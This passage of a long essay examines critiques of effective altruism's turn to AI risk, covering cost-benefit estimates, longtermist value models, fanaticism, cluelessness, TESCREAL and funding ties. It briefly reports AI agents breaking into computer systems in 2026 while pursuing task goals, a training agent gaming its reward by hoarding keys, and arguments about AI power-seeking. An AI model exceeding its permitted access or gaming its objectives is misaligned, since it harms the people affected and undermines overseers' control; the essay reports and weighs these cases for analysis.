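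His more recent paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), challenges the argument that advanced AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful. But money would also help him achieve many of his goals, and he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To conclude that AI would disempower humanity, one has to show that it would care little enough about people to accept the harm to them. He thinks that known training failures fall far short of showing this. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

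A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when trying to complete a hard task. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is better evidence, but the agents weren't trying to take over the world, so it doesn't establish the strong claim he disputes.

### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley ask whether reducing catastrophic risk passes the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety or pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's figures for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) combine to give a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. On those numbers, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

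They propose a package that includes vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years:

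330 million people × 0.00055 = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is more than one and a half times the cost. Even if the government counts only Americans already alive, the benefit is worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With a cut of that size, the department's standard value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

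The argument depends on the 0.1-point figure. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the world that fit the present evidence, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar, but imagining these worlds only makes the guess more vivid and adds no evidence for it. The figure also covers the whole package, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the itemised cost of about $320 billion. For pandemics, they also argue that outbreaks as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century and cost enough to justify the spending by themselves. No comparable record exists for AI disasters.

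A government's test is also much easier to pass than GiveWell's, because its threshold of $7 million per life saved is 1,400 times GiveWell's $5,000. Counting people worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points averts at least 5 million expected deaths, at up to $80,000 each. The more optimistic estimate of 0.5 points lowers that to $16,000, which is still about three times the cost of saving a life with nets. So the package could be an excellent use of taxes even if it is a poor use of donations. A donor could do better by funding only its cheapest parts, or by paying for advocacy that persuades a government to fund the rest, but would need a separate estimate for each.

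### Adding future generations

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future people out of their calculation. If the loss of all future generations matters overwhelmingly, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Private donors don't need voters' consent, and many longtermists think that counting future people makes reducing existential risk astronomically more valuable than anything else.

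Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges this with a model that he takes from Ord. Suppose that each century of human existence is worth v, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If people survive this century, then this century and the ones that may follow are worth v/r in total. At a risk of 20%, that is 5v. Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risks. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is:

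(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The r cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less of a future to save. If r is 20% and f is 10%, survival becomes 2 percentage points more likely and the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2% and f is still 10%, the gain is also 0.1v.

A tenth of a century's value is still an enormous amount of good. Thorstad disputes the claim that the value is astronomical, and his model doesn't change the calculation for people alive today. For a fixed cut in risk, such as 1 in 10,000, counting later centuries multiplies the value of surviving this one by 1/r, where r is the risk per century. When the risk is 20%, that multiplier is only five.

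More generous assumptions don't help much while the risk stays high. If the value of successive centuries grows with the square of time, the gain in the example rises from 0.1v to 4.5v. If the project instead cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain is about 0.56v.

To get a far larger number, defenders need what Thorstad calls the time of perils: the risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. His results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, when the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes, are:

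| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Surviving the danger is worth a great deal if it lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

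Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so fast. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or why it would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and safety more, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model, consumption is the source of the danger, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered diseases think the danger comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way.

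Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to AI donors, that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by giving one authority the means to manage every other risk. Anyone who believes this has a reason to think that getting AI right would secure a very long future, but they also have to believe that the arrangement would last and that later technology would not bring new dangers.

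Defenders don't have to be confident in the time of perils, either. In a forum discussion, Thorstad considered someone who thinks the best longtermist projects are 10¹⁵ times better than the alternatives. If that person gave the time of perils a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the projects would still be 10¹⁰ times better. Thorstad's strategy is to add further discounts until the advantage disappears. One comes from his paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, where, according to a forum summary, he argues that leading models inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

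### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Critics can call it fanatical to base a decision on a small probability because the future is so large. In decision theory, fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough good to any certain modest good. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves regard the charge of fanaticism as one of the strongest objections to strong longtermism, according to a forum summary of Hayden Wilkinson's work on the subject.

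The journalist Dylan Matthews made the charge in a Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), after attending that summer's Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's offices in Mountain View. He described a movement that was turning from global poverty to AI. When he questioned this, people told him that even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh anything done about poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. The number is Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many lives there could be if humanity settled other solar systems and learned to run human minds on computers. Even if the estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10⁴⁰ would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than are alive today.

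*My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces Matthews's objection that this logic could defend "just about anything", including paying a wizard who offers to save the world with a spell, a case close to Pascal's mugging. He also doubted that anyone could tell whether a donation cut the risk by a tiny amount or by an amount many trillions of times smaller. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that people use such tiny probabilities without noticing how much confidence they imply. Nobody knows nearly enough about the future to say that AI safety research has less than one chance in 10⁶⁰ of helping.

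*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that refusing to be fanatical has worse consequences. Suppose someone trades a certain good for a 99% chance of one a thousand times larger, then repeats the trade, each time multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the prize by a thousand. Each trade looks attractive, but after a thousand of them the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 23,000, and further trades make it as small as you like. Anyone who wants to avoid such tiny chances has to refuse one of the attractive trades. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

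This shows that people on either side must accept something unwelcome to be consistent, but not which unwelcome implication donors should accept. Riley Harris illustrates the choice in a summary of Wilkinson's paper, with a donor who can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets or on an attempt to simulate brains that is probably physically impossible. Many people will be more certain that the donor should buy the nets than they are of any principle in Wilkinson's proof.

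Most people who fund AI safety say they don't need fanaticism, because a 10% or even a 1% risk is not tiny. That is a fair answer to Matthews about the size of the danger, but a donor buys only a reduction in it. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, then $5,000 lowers it by 1 in 2 billion. In expectation, that $5,000 saves four lives, compared with one if spent on nets, but it will almost certainly make no difference. Its chance of mattering is much smaller than an average American voter's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, which Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated at about 1 in 60 million.

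People who think voting is worthwhile already accept a small chance of affecting the outcome, and a donor can think of the gift as a share in a larger effort that is much more likely to succeed. The objection is weaker for Coefficient Giving, whose budget is the $1 billion in the example. Still, a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference is far lower than the chance GiveWell's donors expect.

### Does the work help or harm?

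These calculations assume that spending on AI safety reduces the risk. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know even this much about an action's long-run effects, a problem they call cluelessness.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguished cases where uncertainty about an action's indirect effects is harmless from cases where it is troubling. Helping someone across the road may change who meets whom and which children are born, but there is no more reason to expect those effects to be bad than good, so you can ignore them. Bed nets are a harder case because saving children affects population, economic growth and politics. There are specific reasons to think some of these effects are good and others bad, with no clear way to weigh them.

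Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that donors may be unable to say that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better choice than the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. His argument assumes that the evidence supports a wide range of probabilities, and that one action is better than another only if it has the better expected outcome under all of them. Cluelessness therefore threatens the movement's original recommendations as well. Longtermists often respond that donors should choose projects aimed directly at the long-run future, such as preventing an AI catastrophe.

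That helps only if it is clear whether such projects raise or lower risk. Research that makes AI more reliable can also make it easier to sell and so speed up the race, and critics say something similar about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In the conversation with Wiblin, Ord supported a moratorium on superintelligence but accepted that it could backfire. Computing power might accumulate during the moratorium, and many developers might wait just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. The moratorium might equally become normal over time and discourage risky investment.

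In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extended the problem to consequences that nobody has thought of. He argued that people cannot sensibly assign exact probabilities to outcomes they have never imagined, so they may have no grounds for thinking that an attempt to improve the far future does more good than harm. Others have proposed "bracketing", or setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding on the rest. This tends to favour nets, whose near-term benefits are clear. Bracketing helps the case for AI work only if that work's effect on people alive today is also clear.

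A donor who is willing to use exact probabilities can at least calculate how doubt about whether the work helps changes its cost-effectiveness. Suppose that $1 billion has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The net reduction is then 1 in 100,000, and the cost per expected death averted rises from $1,250 to $12,500. For the work to match bed nets, the donor has to be at least 62.5% sure that it helps. That is a modest level of confidence, but Mogensen and DiGiovanni would deny that the evidence supports any single probability.

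### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023, is software that lets people compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk using their own assumptions. Users give a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible results. For an AI project, users decide how likely it is to have any effect, how likely the effect is to be harmful, how large it might be and how much of the future to count. Most simulated projects achieve nothing, so the average depends on a few successes and can change sharply when a user adjusts one input.

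Existential risk work usually looks far more cost-effective than the alternatives when analysts count a very long future and maximise expected value. Much of that advantage disappears if they count only the next few generations, or if they expect the risk to stay high in later centuries, as in Thorstad's model.

Risk aversion can move AI work up or down the ranking, as Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities showed in a 2023 report. Donors who dislike the thought that their money will achieve nothing will rank it low. They might prefer one life saved for certain to the 1 in 2 billion chance of saving everyone, even though the second is worth four lives in expectation. AI work will rank higher for donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world. They will pay more than the expected value to make extinction less likely, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get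 back. Duffy found that campaigns to free hens from cages did well under nearly every attitude to risk she considered. Thorstad is wary of relying on risk aversion to defeat longtermism, since a theory in which it can cancel out an advantage of 10¹⁵ may give it too much weight.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities added two tools for dividing a budget. In the first, donors enter their attitude to risk, their beliefs about the future and how quickly they think returns diminish in each cause, and the tool calculates a split between global health, animals and catastrophic risks. The second represents moral views as members of an imaginary parliament. Users choose how many seats each view gets and how the members settle disagreements, for example by voting or bargaining. The choice of procedure can affect how much money goes to AI work. A few members who see astronomical stakes in the future can outweigh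 everyone else if the members add up their expected values, but they control only their own share if the money is divided among the members.

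## Do critics see a break with the original method, or the same method carried on?

Critics of the focus on AI disagree about whether effective altruism changed. Some think its original way of ranking charities led it to AI. Others think AI was the real priority from the start. A third group thinks the movement had sound principles and stopped following them. The first and third views conflict, because one holds that the movement still follows its original method and the other that it abandoned it.

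### Critics who blame the original method

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan accepted part of the case for well-tested charities. She writes that halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. But she objected to using the same arithmetic where little can be measured. MacAskill had told an Oxford student that running for Parliament had an expected value of £8 million, partly because about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs. Srinivasan asked what figure anyone could put on becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since that would mean valuing an unrecognisably different society.

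She argued that the less certain the inputs are, the less the calculation adds to ordinary judgement and the easier it is to get the answer one wants. Her main example was AI. She said that an argument for helping the poor had become an argument for giving more money to computer research, which suited a movement popular in Silicon Valley.

A convenient conclusion can still be true, and people who build AI have little reason to welcome the claim that it might kill everyone. The *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which discusses a 2023 collection of essays against EA, also points out that revolutionaries, like longtermists, ask people to work for a small increase in the chance of a much better future. But the reviewer concedes Srinivasan's point that an expected-value calculation can weigh only the futures someone has thought of, and that the ones longtermists discuss come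 mostly from a few prominent people and from science fiction.

The philosopher Alice Crary makes a more sweeping argument in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), which criticises the ranking of charities and does not discuss AI. One of her examples is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities much as GiveWell rates health charities. Six of the eight farmed-animal charities it recommended in 2019 mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The organisation said it was more confident about the short-term effects of such reforms than about the long-term effects of trying to change the system. Crary sees this as "measurability bias", which draws money away from political work whose results are hard to count, such as campaigns against the spread of factory farms in the Global South.

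Defenders reply that EA can correct the bias by also assessing political movements, with help from history and social theory. Crary thinks this would fail because people need moral sensitivity and knowledge of a particular history to recognise an injustice, and they lose both when they try to compare all outcomes from a detached standpoint. She concludes that any talk of doing "the most good" is confused.

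In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary extends this argument to existential risk. She calls the turn towards it a "dramatic shift" from helping people and animals now, but blames the change on the same detached method. She argues that people who think they can add up wellbeing across countries and species can also add it up across billions of years, and then any disaster that leaves some humans alive starts to look minor. She objects to Ord and MacAskill ranking climate change, which is already killing people, below AI. She suspects AI ranks higher partly because longtermists think they can deal with it using their existing tools, without changing society.

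Measurability bias cannot explain the focus on AI, however, because the results of AI safety work are among the hardest to measure. Such a bias should have kept the movement focused on bed nets. Crary's explanation therefore depends on her claim that a single scale of good makes no sense. Defenders answer that donors who reject such a scale still face trade-offs, because they have to decide where their money goes. The reviewer of the essay collection gives the example of nursing care for an elderly relative. This might cost £200,000 over five years, about what effective altruists think it costs to prevent the deaths of fifty children.

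Crary edited *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen, but most of the collection has nothing to do with AI. In a review, Weltman counts eleven of the seventeen chapters as focusing on animal ethics. Only chapters 6 and 15 and the editors' closing essay discuss longtermism. Chapter 15 does so as part of an argument about capitalism, and the closing essay is entirely about longtermism but very general.

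The chapter that raises AI risk is Chapter 6, by the philosopher Matthew Halteman. He criticises the millions of dollars that go to affluent, highly educated people working on AI. He thinks it may be wise to spend something on the risk, but he sees how a reasonable person could judge that preventing a dangerous AI fifty years from now costs too much today. Many forecasters now expect such systems much sooner, which weakens this objection.

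### Transhumanism and the TESCREAL argument

Another group of critics thinks the interest in AI is older than effective altruism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping movements and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, spells out the letters:

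- **Transhumanism** is the belief that people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds.
- **Extropianism** and **cosmism** look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that people will build superhuman AI fairly soon.
- **Rationalism** is a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.
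- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the list.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI and have their roots in eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their historical argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first wave of eugenics tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and the second hoped to do so with genetic engineering and other new technology. The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism, as he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was later president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also show that the same people and donors are involved in several of the movements. They want researchers to stop pursuing AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

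In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the movements share some assumptions but denies that they share a creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Both assume that AI will transform the world, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. According to a summary by Globaia, the paper acknowledges that not everyone linked to these movements holds all of the views and that many people in AI don't know about the connection.

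Huxley's opinions about heredity have no bearing on whether an AI system will escape human control. The history can explain why some donors noticed the danger early, and it gives them a reason to re-examine inherited beliefs, such as the idea that a future full of digital minds would be good. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, as Brennan points out, and so do some of the people Torres criticises.

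Torres also warns that longtermists could justify terrible acts in the name of a huge future. The *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* objects that Torres quotes philosophy papers without their assumptions and treats the quotes as practical advice. Brennan finds little evidence that anyone acts on the most extreme thought experiments, and thinks the dispute is really about facts. People who expect AI to cause human extinction within thirty years don't need longtermism to worry about it.

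Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her most useful evidence shows that AI enthusiasts were already comparing the good done per dollar, without trials, before the movement became known for bed nets. In 2002, five years before GiveWell began, the Singularity Institute told potential donors that creating superhuman AI would do the most good for their money, asking, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" A few years later, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would add more healthy years to people's lives than feeding the starving.

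By April 2026, Crary had adopted a similar history. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), she says longtermism "comes before not after EA". She notes that Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007 and that Ord was active on one of his blogs by 2009, and infers that Ord would have known about this route to the idea. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Ord's pledge came from an interest in AI. Peter Singer had been arguing since 1972 that people in rich countries should give much more to the poor, and Crary herself says early EA "wasn't AI-oriented".

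In the same talk she doubted that language models would become agents, by which she meant beings that can step back from an impulse and ask whether they should act on it. The argument for AI risk depends on systems pursuing goals over long tasks in ways their developers did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and not on agency in her sense.

### Was global poverty the bait?

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses the founders of deliberate deception. She says they planned from the first day to attract people with global poverty and then move them on to AI, citing years of forum posts. In 2011, an influential member of Giving What We Can wrote that the movement's careers project should talk about "lives saved" in public and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. In 2013, Yudkowsky called existential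 risk "the actual plot" and said the rest of EA mattered mainly because it brought people in. In 2015, Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that people should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Even Brennan complained in 2017 that people who donated only to MIRI were writing introductions to EA full of examples about poverty.

These posts are good evidence that influential people played down AI in public, but weaker evidence of a plan by the founders. Yudkowsky founded neither GiveWell nor Giving What We Can, and Karnofsky was publicly criticising Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. MacAskill wrote that year that reducing existential risk "dwarfed" relieving poverty if you took the arguments for it seriously, but he added that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing to do. He also observed that new members often began with poverty and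 changed their minds when they heard those arguments. One would expect this whether organisers were deceiving newcomers or honestly persuading them.

A 2019 guide for people introducing others to EA advised them to mention a wide range of causes, because someone drawn in by evidence-based poverty work might feel misled at an event about speculative research. People who joined for tested programmes and then felt pushed towards AI have a stronger complaint than donors who paid for nets, because those donors did get nets. Sam Hilton, a former organiser, said in 2020 that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had seemed to have a hidden agenda to move him into AI.

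If Weiss-Blatt is right, the leaders misled the public about their priorities but did not abandon their standards, because they had never treated trials as essential. She also objects that EA lobbies governments to license AI developers and make them legally liable for harm, whereas Crary thinks EA leaves powerful institutions alone.

### Who gets to decide which risks matter

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp studied existential risk and wanted the work to continue. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a small group with unusual values had defined the field. They called its dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach" and said it combined transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing. Few people hold all three views, yet under this framework a future in which humanity survives comfortably but never develops advanced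 technology can count as an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp proposed that researchers separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which future would be best. They also wanted the field to borrow methods from established risk assessment, include a wider range of people and give the public a say in its policy recommendations.

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson lists these critics among those who think longtermism is easy to reject once one drops a disputed theory such as utilitarianism. He argues that rejecting it is much harder, and that doubts about whether anyone can improve the far future are a better reason to do so. His reply does not address their complaint about who makes the decisions. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test partly answers that complaint, because it relies on values that government agencies already apply.

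When the paper came out, Cremer wrote on the movement's forum that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over it. Some of the disagreements were about whether EA funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. She urged the movement to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work, make funding decisions transparent and give ordinary members a say in them.

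The movement acted on some of this criticism. In 2022 organisers ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of EA. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major EA donor and was later convicted of fraud. After the collapse, Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, began to split into independent organisations. But neither members nor the public gained any control over the largest funder's budget.

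Nobody held a vote on funding bed nets either, but GiveWell has at least used a survey of about 2,000 people in Ghana and Kenya to help decide how to weigh saving lives against raising incomes. An AI safety funder cannot survey everyone its decisions might affect, although it could ask a representative sample which risks and futures they care about.

### Insiders, investors and Anthropic

Jacob Davis, who wrote the Jacobin article on where EA's money goes, thinks the movement has broken with its principles. He finds it hard to deny that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better choice than many other charities. He mainly objects that the movement's principles now matter less than supporting a small, privileged group around the technology industry, with its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

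Davis also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests of neglectedness and tractability. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, had just begun listing on the stock market at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, and Davis thinks few problems in history have been less neglected. He adds that nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe, and that much safety research has mainly improved the performance of AI systems.

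Anthropic's valuation is a poor measure of spending on safety, because investors are paying for expected profits and AI companies spend most of the money they raise on building and running their systems. But Davis is right that AI safety is much less neglected than in 2016. AI companies also have a commercial reason to fund research that makes their products more reliable, so donors probably do more good by paying for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent testing. His point about tractability is weaker, because a donor can reduce a danger without a plan for ending it, just as bed nets save lives although nobody has a complete plan for eradicating malaria.

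Money in any specialised field circulates among specialists, including in malaria research, where researchers know the people who fund them. But outsiders have to rely much more on the funder's judgement when the results are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety.

The ties to Anthropic make that judgement harder to trust. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who also advised the funder. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, Moskovitz invested in it early, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. These ties do not prove that anyone made a bad grant, and disclosure lets outsiders take the relationships into account. But people who depend on Anthropic's success, or on donors who do, may be reluctant to support a policy that would badly damage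 the company, such as a long halt to AI development.

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is now too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Defenders can answer that people inside the companies may be able to make them safer. That answer would be more convincing if those people said in advance what actions by their company would make them leave or oppose it.

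The conflict of interest now affects global health too, since a fall in the value of AI companies could reduce what Coefficient Giving has to spend on bed nets.

### Peter Singer and the case for a partial break

Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) praises GiveWell's research but points to a "disconnect" between the movement's demand for hard evidence in some areas and its acceptance of conjecture in others. The article accepts that the turn to AI follows in one sense from EA's utilitarian roots, but argues that the movement has lost accountability. If an AI grant achieves nothing, there may be no measurement to show it, and the grantmakers can go on believing that their work is vital.

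Singer, whose ideas did the most to inspire EA, holds a similar position, though he takes extinction seriously. In 2013 he argued with Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage that reducing extinction risk deserved much more attention. But he objects to making it humanity's overriding concern. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he warned that this would make present suffering look trivial and could justify almost anything. He recalled that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of the future to excuse their crimes, but added that he did not think any current longtermist would support atrocities.

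Singer preferred measures that lower the risk of extinction and also help people now or in the near future. In a passage that Crary quotes, he wrote that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve humanity's long-term prospects "as almost anything else we might do", and that it will have been worth doing even if the present is not a turning point in history. His charity, The Life You Can Save, still raises money for people in extreme poverty. Crary rejects his remedy because it would return the movement to the method she blames.

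Singer's claim about poverty is convenient for someone who already wanted to fight it. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about EA, called this kind of reasoning "suspicious convergence" in 2016. If donors chose bed nets because they save children cheaply, it would be a remarkable coincidence if nets were also among the best ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. But Singer's preference for measures that help people whether or not they prevent a catastrophe doesn't depend on that coincidence. It also allows some work on AI, such as testing whether AI agents will break into computer systems, which protects people today and reduces the risk of a larger disaster.
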